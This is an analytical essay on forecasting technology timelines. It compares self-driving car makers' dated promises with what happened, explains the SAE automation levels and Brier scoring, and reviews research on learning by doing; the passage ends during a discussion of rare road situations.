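# Can analysis predict how hard a technology will be? Self-driving cars and the forecasting of technology timelines

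## What a timeline forecast claims, and two ways to reach one

A timeline forecast states when a defined event in the development of a technology will happen, such as when a fusion plant will sell electricity or when a taxi will arrive without a driver. Every such forecast raises the question of whether anyone can work out how hard a complicated machine will be to develop before anyone has built and used one. Self-driving cars have become the usual example in this debate because nearly every large car maker and technology company set a date for them, often 2020, and missed it, as the transport engineer Steven Shladover recalled in the *Scientific American* article *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* (2021).

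A forecaster can judge how hard a technology will be in two ways. One is a priori analysis, which is reasoning from principles, task descriptions or models before anyone has experience building and using the technology. The other is to draw on practical experience, which is what people learn by building, testing and operating it.

John Salvatier's essay *Reality has a surprising amount of detail* (2017) gives a small example of the difference. Salvatier and his father were building stairs for a garage and had to find the angle at which to cut two long boards. Salvatier wanted to calculate it with trigonometry, while his father wanted to trace it. Salvatier later decided that drawing a diagram was probably a good idea but computing the angle probably wasn't, because wood warps as it dries and the calculation assumes a straight board. Screws also go in slightly crooked and pull the brackets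 out of line, and a bracket is very hard to correct once its holes are made.

Salvatier's stairs example supports learning from experience, but another of Salvatier's examples gives analysis a larger role. A rocket weighs far less once it has burned most of its fuel, so a reusable rocket can't hover over its landing spot unless its engines can throttle down to a small fraction of full thrust. An engineer can calculate this from the weights and the thrust. Analysis can therefore reveal some of the awkward details of a new technology, but not others, such as the warp in a particular board. Much of the disagreement about forecasting is over how much of the difficulty analysis can reveal, and whether anyone can tell in advance.

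We also learn more from some kinds of practical experience than from others. We learn less from a demonstration on a chosen road than from a long test with a safety driver, and less from either than from a year of carrying the public with no one on board to take over.

### Four events that go by one name

The "arrival" of self-driving cars can mean at least four events: someone shows that they are possible, someone makes one work in a demonstration, they become reliable enough to run without supervision, or they come into wide use. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built the long list of dated predictions he posted at New Year 2018 around distinctions of this kind. In his view, having ideas is easy, turning them into reality is hard, and deploying them at scale is harder still.

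Nuclear fusion shows how far apart in time the events can be. Fusion is clearly possible, since the Sun runs on it and the first full-scale thermonuclear bomb went off in 1952. Engineers have worked on fusion reactors since the 1950s, but in 2018 Brooks still doubted that many people would believe any date for practical fusion power.

Self-driving cars were demonstrated early. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour, with people inside who kept their hands off the controls. Brooks began to see reports of empty cars on public roads only thirty years later, in the last weeks of 2017, when Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was running them in Phoenix, Arizona. Someone who predicted in 1985 that a car would drive itself down a motorway before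 1990, and that human drivers would be unnecessary by 1995, would have been right about the first and badly wrong about the second. The success of the first forecast would not have indicated that the second would fail.

Wide use can lag too, even when the engineering is finished. Brooks's example is IPv6, the internet addressing scheme that engineers defined by 1996 because the older scheme, IPv4, was going to run out of addresses. No technical obstacle prevented the switch. In 2010 the target for full adoption was 2012, but in 2014 IPv4 still carried 99% of traffic. Brooks admits that, by his own rules of thumb, he would have expected universal adoption by about 2010.

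Robotaxis (taxis that carry paying passengers with no driver on board, though remote staff may advise the car) are now somewhere between running unsupervised and being widely used. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and over 400,000 rides a week as of February 2026. That is plainly a working service, but Brooks estimated that 0.01% of US cars is about 26,000, so Waymo's fleet is only about 0.001% of them, although a taxi works many more hours a day than a private car. Whether robotaxis have "arrived" depends on which event the forecaster meant. Brooks specified that his milestones require a sustainable business whose owners make money from the cars, so demonstrations don't count.

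### How to read a company's promise

Companies usually describe their plans using the levels of driving automation, a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by the engineering society SAE International. The names below come from the society's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

| Level | SAE's name | Who drives | Who copes when the system can't go on |
|---|---|---|---|
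| 0 | No driving automation | The person | The person |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The person, with help on steering or on speed | The person |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The person, who watches the road while the system steers and controls speed | The person, with or without warning |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system, within set limits | The person, when the system asks |
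| 4 | High driving automation | The system, within set limits | The system |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system, anywhere a person could drive | The system |

The big step is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the person stops being the driver. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee, rejected the marketing term "Level 2-plus", telling Brooke and Visnic (2021) in *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*, "There are no in-betweens!" She illustrates the step from Level 3 to Level 4 with a car that has a failure on a bridge with no hard shoulder. A Level 4 car has to reach safety without a person's help. A Level 3 car may be able to pull over by itself on many roads, but its maker doesn't guarantee that it always will, so a person has to be ready to take over.

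Forecasts of narrow goals on this scale can be quite accurate. In 2017, Honda expected to have a Level 3 car on sale by 2020. The car came out in March 2021, which Gizmodo Australia's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?* counted as three months late.

SAE assigns a level to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can be at Level 2 on one road and Level 3 on another. The level describes the role that the designers gave the system. Unlike a safety rating, it doesn't measure how well the system performs, so a Level 4 system that drives badly is still Level 4.

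The "set limits" in the table are the operational design domain: the places, weather and road types where an automated car is allowed to drive itself. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), also lists speed range and time of day. A company can make Level 4 much easier to reach by shrinking this domain. A slow shuttle on a single sunny loop and a taxi that covers a whole city through the winter may both be Level 4, so a reader can't tell from the label alone which one a company means. The domain can also grow after launch. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes small, low-speed local services expanding over time into entirely different capabilities.

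Only Level 5 removes the limits, and some people in the industry doubt that anyone will reach it. John Krafcik, who then ran Waymo, said in November 2018 that autonomy would always have some constraints, according to The CEO Magazine's *Autonomous car makers readjust their sensors*.

What a forecast claims also depends on who is in the car. California requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Under the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles at each test stage and write a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. The mileage requirement alone is easy for a large fleet to meet. Waymo says its cars drive over four million miles a week, and at that rate they cover 50,000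 miles in about two hours.

A car with nobody in it may still rely on a person elsewhere. Suppose a double-parked van blocks the lane, and the only way past is across a double yellow line. The car signals a control room. If someone there steers it past the van with a joystick, that is remote driving, and Wendling puts the car at Level 3 because a human takes over the driving. If the person only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the car is Level 4. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021) makes the same distinction, stating that a remote assistant never takes control.

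It is hard to find out how much the cars depend on this help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). All seven used remote assistants, and none would disclose how often the assistants step in. Tesla told Markey's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at a time, or one for every 43 vehicles, so they can't be watching every car. The company says they answer requests from the car, which may reject their advice. In one incident that federal investigators examined, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote assistant.

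Suppose a company makes a typical promise: "We will have Level 4 cars on the road by 2021." It could keep that promise with one test car on one loop and an employee in the driver's seat throughout, because the level depends on the car's design and a safety driver doesn't change it. Most listeners would have pictured a car they could hail or buy.

### How to score a forecast

To score a forecast fairly, a judge needs three things from the forecaster: an event defined well enough that people will later agree whether it happened, a date, and a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out as the average squared gap between probability and outcome. Write f for the stated probability and o for the outcome, with o = 1 if the event happened by the date and o = 0 if it didn't. Over N forecasts,

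Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Glenn Brier's original version of 1950 runs from 0 to 2, so published scores are sometimes double what one expects.) Suppose two people forecast that a robotaxi service will open in some city by a given date, one at 90% and one at 30%, and it doesn't open:

(0.9 − 0)² = 0.81  
(0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

If the service had opened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline.

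Squaring the error gives a forecaster an incentive to report the probability she believes. If she believes the chance is p but announces f, her expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). She cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when f equals p, so she gets her best (lowest) expected score by announcing p. The further she exaggerates, the worse her expected score. A chief executive who gives investors a date does not have this incentive.

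A good forecaster should also be calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events happen. ForecastWatch's *Brier Score (BS)* gives the example of rain falling 30% of the time when you say 30%. Calibration isn't enough, because someone who forecasts the average frequency of rain every day will be calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Checking calibration also takes many forecasts. A weather forecaster can compare a forecast with the outcome every day, while someone who forecasts technologies may have to wait ten years. Technology outcomes also tend to arrive together, since whatever delays one company's robotaxi probably delays its rivals' as well.

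A bare date such as "by 2021" can't be scored because it doesn't include a probability f. The speaker may have thought the event barely more likely than not, at 51%, or almost certain, at 99%. If the event doesn't happen, the first forecast scores 0.26, an ordinary miss, and the second scores 0.98, close to the worst possible, but nobody can tell from the date which forecast was made. The date may not have been a forecast at all, since managers also announce dates as targets to hurry their engineers. A historian can still usefully record that the date passed and measure by how much it was missed.

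More careful statements can also be incomplete. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* (2022), Jeff Atwood announced a $10,000 bet with his fellow programmer John Carmack, with the stake going to charity. Carmack is betting that Level 5 cars will be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. The event and the date are clear, and Carmack could lose even if Level 4 robotaxis were everywhere by then. But an even bet shows only whether each man thought the probability was above or below 50%. Brooks marks many of his predictions "no earlier than" a certain year, such as 2022 for the first restricted driverless taxi service in a major US city. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so this one would have been correct even if the service had taken until 2045.

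Forecasters who accept all this still need a way to estimate a probability, and there are three main views on how to do it. The first is that people learn how hard a technology is by building and using it. As Krafcik said in 2018, "You don't know what you don't know until you're actually in there". The second is that careful analysis of the task can reveal much of the difficulty before the technology is built. The third is that a forecaster should start from how long similar technologies took and how earlier forecasts about them turned out, then adjust for the details of the case.

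## How car makers and robotaxi companies set and moved their dates

### From the desert races to Google

The companies that promised self-driving cars in the 2010s had seen a decade of very fast progress, which started with a race that nobody finished. In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert in under ten hours. More than 100 teams applied, and 15 vehicles reached the starting line. The best of them travelled 7.4 miles, according to *DARPA Grand Challenge*, a paper on how the organisers monitored and controlled the event. The race was meant to help meet an official target of making a third of America's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, which the armed forces missed by a wide margin.

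DARPA held the race again in October 2005. DARPA (2014) counts 195 entrants, and five of their vehicles completed the 132-mile course. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes, an average of about 19 miles an hour. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock city in Victorville, California, where the cars had to deal with junctions and other traffic. A team from Carnegie Mellon University won.

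The best distance went from 7 miles to 132 in nineteen months, and two years after that the cars were driving through a town. These were all demonstrations. The desert course had no ordinary traffic, and the streets in Victorville had no members of the public. Still, the rapid improvement made it tempting to expect progress to continue at the same pace. DARPA credits the races with creating a research community that made fleets of autonomous cars "a near certainty" a decade later.

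Google began its self-driving project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team. It also hired Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon. By 2015, Urmson hoped to have the cars ready before his elder son was old enough to drive. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. By then car makers had started to announce dates.

### The promises of 2015 to 2018

In December 2015, the Chinese search company Baidu said it aimed to have self-driving vehicles on the road in three years and in mass production in five. Its test car had just driven itself around a route in Beijing.

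Ford followed in August 2016 with the promise that people now quote most often. It said that by 2021 it would have a fully autonomous car with no steering wheel or pedals, which would work for a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service before Ford sold any to consumers (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). *Ford Sets a Date for Its Autonomous Vehicle Future* (Alexander, 2016) reported that Ford expected private buyers to wait several years longer, and described the audience at the launch as "strangely unenthusiastic". Ford backed the date with money, including a $75 million stake in Velodyne, which made laser sensors, and planned to double its team in Silicon Valley (Electrek, 2016). BMW and Volvo were also aiming for driverless cars by 2021, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands* judged Ford's plan the most robust that the public had seen.

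A month later John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, went further. He predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years and all of them within ten, and that private car ownership would end in large cities by 2025. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) reported that, as interim steps, he expected cars on fixed routes as early as 2017 and cars that could vary their route at under 25 miles an hour from 2018, but that he didn't say exactly how Lyft would get there so quickly.

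In January 2018, General Motors, which had bought the start-up Cruise two years before, promised a robotaxi service by 2019. It asked the federal government for permission to deploy a version of the Chevrolet Bolt without manual controls. Korosec (2018), in *GM Wants to Launch a Self-Driving Car Without a Steering Wheel*, described the petition as a step towards launching the service by that date. The Express Tribune's *No pedal to the metal in GM's planned self-driving Cruise AV car* (2018) likewise reported that the car would join GM's first commercial ride-sharing fleet in 2019. The design already included a way for the car to open its doors for passengers who couldn't.

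Waymo, the most experienced of these companies, set the shortest deadline. In the spring of 2018 it said it would open a taxi service that year with nobody in the driver's seat. At the end of May it agreed to take up to 62,000 Chrysler Pacifica minivans from Fiat Chrysler.

The table below compares these promises with what happened. Each company's deadline is taken as December of the year it named, and waits are counted in whole months. The quotations come from Ford's announcement as published in The Machinist, Zimmer's essay, published as *Lyft Co-Founder*, and GM's description of its car in Style Magazine's *Meet the Cruise AV* (2018).

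| Company and date | What it promised | Wait promised | The company's own wait | First company to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, December 2015 | Self-driving vehicles in mass production within five years | 5 years | 6 years 8 months to a paid taxi with nobody in the front seats; no mass-market car yet | For the taxi, Waymo, after 4 years 10 months |
| Ford, August 2016 | "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation in 2021" | 5 years 4 months | Not yet; Ford gave up in October 2022 | Waymo, after 4 years 2 months, though not in high volume |
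| Lyft, September 2016 | "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of Lyft rides" within five years | 5 years | Not yet, after 10 years 3 months | Nobody among the big ride-hailing companies |
| GM, January 2018 | A car with no "steering wheel, pedals or other manual controls" on the road in 2019 | 1 year 11 months | Not yet; GM gave up in December 2024 | Zoox in 2025, with free rides; Tesla, with paid rides, after 8 years 8 months |
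| Waymo, spring 2018 | Taxis with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of 2018 | 7 months, counted from May | 2 years 5 months | Waymo |
| Waymo, May 2018 | Up to 62,000 minivans | No date for the full number | Not yet | Nobody in the United States |

Ford is the standard example of a company that got its date wrong, and it failed completely to keep its promise. But a prediction in August 2016 that some company would be running a commercial Level 4 taxi service by the end of 2021 would have been right with more than a year to spare, because Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020. The industry as a whole missed only the "high-volume" part of Ford's promise, since Waymo's service in 2020 covered just part of the Phoenix suburbs.

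Lyft's promise also failed on volume, and by much more. Lyft reported about 828 million rides for 2024, or around 16 million a week. Waymo's weekly rides in March 2026 equalled about 3% of that. Zimmer's second deadline, for all of Lyft's rides, passed in September 2026.

Waymo's 2018 agreement to buy up to 62,000 minivans shows how large a fleet it was preparing for. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. That is about 6% of 62,000. Waymo never promised to buy all the minivans, but it would not have reserved that many if it had expected to need only 4,000.

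### How the companies took the dates back

Waymo met its target year by launching a more limited service than it had promised. The paid service opened near Phoenix on 5 December 2018 with an employee behind the wheel, and only for a few hundred people who had already been riding as testers. Krafcik had lowered expectations in November with his remark about constraints.

In April 2019 Ford's new chief executive, Jim Hackett, told the Detroit Economic Club, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." He said Ford would still have a self-driving car in 2021, but the problem was so complex that the car would have narrow uses inside a mapped area. A year later Ford moved the launch of its service to 2022, saying the pandemic had made it unsure how customers would want to travel. In December 2021 some Lyft passengers in Miami could hail a self-driving Ford with safety drivers on board.

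The system in those cars came from Argo AI, a Pittsburgh start-up that Ford had backed with $1 billion in 2017 and that Volkswagen joined later. The two car makers shut it down in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that Argo had failed to attract new investors and that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. Jim Farley, who had replaced Hackett, added that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to create the technology itself. Ford shifted its work to driver assistance. Lyft had already sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million in 2021.

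GM gave up its 2019 date in July of that year. Dan Ammann, the former GM president who was running Cruise, said the cars needed more testing. GM was also waiting on the regulator. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, noted that NHTSA didn't publish GM's petition for an exemption until 19 March 2019, fourteen months after GM announced it, and that publication only began the public process. The delay explains why GM had no car without a steering wheel in 2019, but not why it had no driverless taxi at all, since Bolts with steering wheels needed no exemption and weren't ready for driverless service either.

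In June 2022, 4 years and 5 months after GM's announcement, Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco. The rides ran at night, at up to 30 miles an hour, in cars with ordinary controls. In August 2023 California let Cruise charge for rides across the city at all hours. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise then took its driverless cars off the road across the country.

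GM stopped paying for Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to build up the business. Like Ford, it moved the engineers to driver assistance.

The early reasons, from Hackett and Ammann, are about the technology. Chief executives would rather not give such reasons, which makes them more believable. The later reasons are about money. A company that closes a division has a strong incentive to talk about capital and competition, so it is hard to tell whether it could have solved the problem but at too high a cost, or did not know how to solve it. In practice the two overlap, because a problem that takes five years longer than planned also costs five more years of salaries.

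Federal rules and the pandemic can't fully explain the delays at GM and Ford, because Waymo faced both and still carried the public without drivers in 2020. This is only a rough comparison, since Waymo had a head start of several years and a very rich parent. Argo or Cruise might have done the same with ten more years of funding. By August 2024 more than 150,000 people were waiting for access to Waymo in Los Angeles, and its competitors had "fallen further behind", according to Fortune (2024).

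### Robotaxi service in December 2026

Waymo has grown quickly since then. It gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. It passed 250,000 a week in April 2025 and reported 500,000 in March 2026, when it served ten markets, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. It gave 15 million rides in 2025.

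Waymo kept adding cities through the year. On 1 September it began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities after that launch, while Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas. A city's opening date can mean either the first rides or the opening to the general public. The September launch admitted people from a waiting list, and Waymo opened San Diego and Tampa to anyone with the app only on 14 October. By mid-November it was running in 15 metropolitan areas, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

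Waymo has not published a higher weekly total since March. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report from early December, still gives more than 500,000. Newer figures are available only for California, where companies must file their trip data with the Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026) analyzed the July to September filing in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was its best month there and 50% above September 2025. But July and August were weak, after Waymo had taken its cars off the freeways in May, and the quarter's total was 3% lower than the previous quarter's.

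Most of Waymo's business still seems to be in California. Its rides there peaked in April at about 330,000 a week, two-thirds of the national figure the company had announced a few weeks earlier. The new cities greatly expand the area Waymo serves, but so far they have probably added much less to its passenger numbers.

The same filing has some of the data missing from Senator Markey's inquiry on how often remote staff help the cars. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops in which the remote team helped them, or about 4 for every 100 rides. That is 4.9 for every 1,000 miles, the same as in the previous quarter. If every stop happened with a passenger on board, someone who took a Waymo to work and back every day would experience one every two or three weeks, but many probably happen in empty cars. Hubbard also found that the cars had no rider for 47.9% of their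 miles in the quarter, up from 41.1%.

Those empty miles matter for Brooks's test of a sustainable business. Waymo is still growing on investors' money. When it announced a $16 billion funding round in February, Waymo (2026) wrote, "We are no longer proving a concept; we are scaling a commercial reality". In the same announcement, it said it was "laying the groundwork" for service in over 20 additional cities in 2026, including Tokyo and London. If that was a promise to open in 20 cities within the year, Waymo was well behind by November, with nine more metropolitan areas than in February. If it promised only groundwork, nobody can show that it failed. Its goal for Toronto, to have its first riders there in 2028, is easier to check.

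The service also has firm limits, which can tighten. In Las Vegas it covers 24 square miles. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It kept operating on ordinary streets, including in Los Angeles, where it has more than 1,000 cars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

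Tesla has become the second large operator in the United States. Its taxis are Model Ys and Cybercabs, which are two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla began charging for Cybercab rides in Austin, Texas, in September 2026. Within hours NHTSA opened an investigation into how Tesla had decided that a car without controls met federal standards, and in October some Model Ys still carried human safety monitors, as The Standard's *Tesla aims to sell Cybercab robotaxis by end of year* (2026) reported. Tesla brought the Cybercab to Dallas on 19 November and has announced Miami for 10 December.

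Tesla had more driverless cars registered in Texas than Waymo in mid-November, 1,507 against 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). Teslarati is an enthusiasts' site, but the figures come from the state. As the article warns, a registered car may not be carrying anyone, so rides would be a better comparison.

Zoox, which Amazon owns, built its vehicle from scratch, with seats that face each other and no controls. It has carried the public in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco since 2025 and has passed 1 million riders (Los Angeles Times, *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*, 2026). In Santa Monica, where it started in November, only employees and their friends and families can ride until next year. Zoox could not charge for rides until July 2026, when it won the first federal exemption to sell them in a purpose-built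 car without a steering wheel, for up to 2,500 cars a year (Popa, *Zoox wins first US approval to charge for no-wheel robotaxi rides*, 2026). GM had asked to deploy such a car eight and a half years earlier. In September, Zoox's rides in San Francisco were still free (TechSpot, *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides*, 2026).

In China, Baidu started paid rides with no staff in the car in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022. It had made the oldest promise in the table and, at least for taxis, kept it less than two years after the promised date. Baidu said that its service, Apollo Go, passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about the level Waymo had reached six months before. Its Chinese rivals Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis, and WeRide has expanded to Abu Dhabi.

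### The taxi and the private car

All of these services are taxis that work within set limits. Ford, Lyft, GM and Waymo had promised taxis too, and Ford had said outright that private buyers would have to wait. But much of the public heard that they would own a self-driving car by 2020 or 2021, partly because of headlines. Durbin's headline on the Ford announcement included the words "a fully autonomous car by 2021", and readers had to read the article to learn that the car would be for hire.

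Some people in the industry did promise self-driving cars for private owners. BMW and Volvo both had plans for 2021, but neither was selling a driverless car at the end of that year. Elon Musk of Tesla has predicted more often than anyone else that a car will be able to drive itself anywhere. As of December 2026, nobody sells such a car. Tesla's most advanced system for ordinary owners, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is only Level 2.

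The Cybercab comes closest to being an exception. Tesla began taking orders from selected customers in November, at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the software. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk said the company would sell "a few" that month, as Levin reported in *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*. Musk also said that Tesla had not finished the software an owner needs to keep the car from getting stuck with no way to rescue it, and that he expected it in a week or two.

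If Tesla delivers the personal Cybercab, people will for the first time own a self-driving car with no controls for them to take over. But the car will work only inside the areas that Tesla's taxis serve, according to Teslarati's *Welcome to Vice City* (2026). In Miami, that area is about 59 square miles and excludes Miami Beach. An owner won't be able to drive there manually, because the car has no steering wheel.

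## The view that difficulty is learned by building and using

Krafcik's remark that you don't know what you don't know until you are in there restates an argument that economists of innovation have made about aircraft, radar and telephone exchanges since at least the 1960s. The simple version is that builders will gather information that a forecaster doesn't have. The economists went further and argued that some of the facts that decide how hard a machine will be to perfect don't exist yet when engineers design it. Other facts are already visible, but nobody sees why they matter until the machine breaks down.

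### Aircraft, radar and telephone exchanges

The economist Nathan Rosenberg (1982), in *Inside the Black Box*, gave metal fatigue in aeroplanes as an example of a fault that appears only after extensive use. Von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, cite Rosenberg's figure that maintaining a jet engine may cost only 30% as much after ten years of service as it did at first, because the people who run it learn how to look after it. An airline that bought the engine in its first year could not have known that figure. Rosenberg's chapter *Learning by using* is mainly about the small improvements that follow a big invention, which in his view determine how much the invention raises productivity.

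Some of this learning takes calendar time, however much money a company spends. Rosenberg quotes William Hughes, who studied power stations and found that some problems don't appear until a generating unit has run for a few years. Building more units of the same kind doesn't reveal those problems sooner, so Hughes thought the industry should build only about two to six pioneering units in the first two or three years. A robotaxi company can collect miles faster by adding cars, but it still has to wait to see how they perform over several winters and how their sensors age.

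Bell Laboratories' experience introducing electronic telephone exchanges was closer to that of the robotaxi companies. Its engineers had to program a computer-like machine to respond correctly to whatever callers did, and they later admitted they had underestimated the difficulty. According to a 1975 history of the laboratories that Rosenberg quotes, only real traffic could smooth out the program, "a process that could never have taken place in the development laboratory".

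Burton Klein's *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (1962) gives rough figures for how much work remains between a first test and a finished product. Klein worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, and drew on about fifty case studies of mostly military projects, including twelve airborne radar programmes. Engineers had understood the principles of nearly all these radars since the end of the Second World War. Yet in ten of the twelve programmes, the work after the first full-scale test cost several times as much as all the work before it.

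Klein divided development into three rough stages. Engineers first overcome the main technical obstacles, then make the parts reliable, and finally fit the parts to one another and to the place where people will use them. He thought the second stage was among the hardest to predict. Engineers ran equipment until it broke, changed it, and ran it again under harder conditions. Sometimes experts could not agree on why it had broken. The stages also overlap, because a serious reliability problem can force a redesign that creates new technical problems.

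Klein did not think all engineering was like this. A bridge builder mostly applies existing knowledge, and the finished bridge usually behaves as expected. His RAND colleagues Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, found the same contrast when they compared early and late estimates of what 22 military aircraft and missiles would cost to produce. After they adjusted for inflation and for changes in the number ordered, the latest estimate for cargo and tanker planes averaged 1.2 times the first. For missiles, which were much newer, it averaged between four and six times the first, depending on the method. Ignorance doesn't explain all of the increase. Marshall and Meckling point out that the Air Force usually paid whatever a project cost, so contractors had a reason to start with a low figure. But that applied to cargo planes too, so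 novelty probably explains much of the difference between them and missiles.

### Twenty-two surprises in a factory

These examples show that problems appear late, but not why nobody sees them earlier. Von Hippel and Tyre tried to find out by tracing individual problems to their causes. They studied two machines that a large computer manufacturer had developed for its own factories. One used a laser to check tiny dots of solder paste on circuit boards. The other used a robot arm with a camera to place electronic components on those dots. When the study began, the first had been in use for 18 months and the second for two years.

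Interviews identified 27 problems that users had encountered after installation, had considered serious enough to fix, and could by then explain. Users or developers had known about five of them beforehand, but the other 22 had surprised both groups. For each surprise, von Hippel and Tyre asked what information the designers would have needed to avoid it, and where that information was during the design.

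| Where the information was at the time of design | Surprises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the factory, but unknown to the designers | 5 | Some circuit boards were yellow |
| Known to the designers, who didn't use it | 10 | Components slid sideways off mounds of solder paste |
| Nowhere yet: people using the machine created it later | 5 | Operators found that they needed a quick way to shift a component's position |
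| Nowhere yet: other engineers in the plant created it later | 2 | A thinner coating on the boards confused the laser |

The yellow boards show how an ordinary fact can cause trouble. The robot arm's camera had to pick out metal patterns against the colour of the board. It worked well on the sample boards the factory had sent the designers, which happened to be green, but failed on light yellow boards in the factory. The factory staff knew that colours varied but didn't know that this would matter to the designers, and the designers never thought to ask.

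The designers knew about the solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in the laboratory because solder would have subjected it to costly rules on hazardous materials. Tape is flat, so the components stayed where the arm put them. Solder paste sits in small mounds, and a component whose legs touched the side of a mound slid off.

Critics of the experience view could argue from these counts that better analysis might have prevented about two-thirds of the surprises, since the information already existed in 15 of the 22 cases and the designers had it in ten. Von Hippel and Tyre reply that having the information is different from knowing that it matters. A circuit board has many properties, including colour, weight, stiffness and resonant frequency. Its colour became relevant only when the designers chose to use a camera, and yellow was a problem only because of the particular camera and lighting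 they picked. If a board has 20 properties and a machine has 20, there are 400 pairs that might clash, and every design change means checking many of them again, so it often takes less work to switch the machine on and see what breaks.

That makes analysis laborious but not impossible, as von Hippel and Tyre accept. Designers can simulate the workplace more fully, search systematically for chains of failure, or hire engineers who have seen similar machines go wrong. The designers of nuclear power plants do a great deal of this because learning from accidents would be too dangerous. The remaining seven surprises are harder to deal with, since they came from decisions that other people made after the machine arrived. People in a factory will keep changing how they work, whereas the stresses on a supersonic aircraft won't change while an engineer studies them, even though she may not yet understand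 them.

The study covers two machines in one company. It counts the problems that reached the factory floor, but not those that the designers foresaw and prevented. They might have caught 20 problems or 2,000 through analysis before installation, so the study can't show what share of the total difficulty they failed to predict.

What testing reveals also depends on where it happens. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, found that different settings contain different clues to what is wrong with a machine. Years of laboratory testing with tape may not reveal the problem with solder, just as years of driving with an employee at the wheel may not reveal what happens when nobody is there to close a door.

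### Why roads take longer than factories

Most of the clashes that existed from the start in the two factories were discovered within a month of installation. Problems on the road take far longer to discover because of the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to determine whether a car is safe.

Suppose a city has 10,000 kinds of rare situation, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles. Each kind hardly matters on its own, but together they come up about once every 1,000 miles. A test fleet that has driven a million miles will have met only about 950 of them. Even if its engineers perfect how the cars handle those 950, about 90% of the danger remains.

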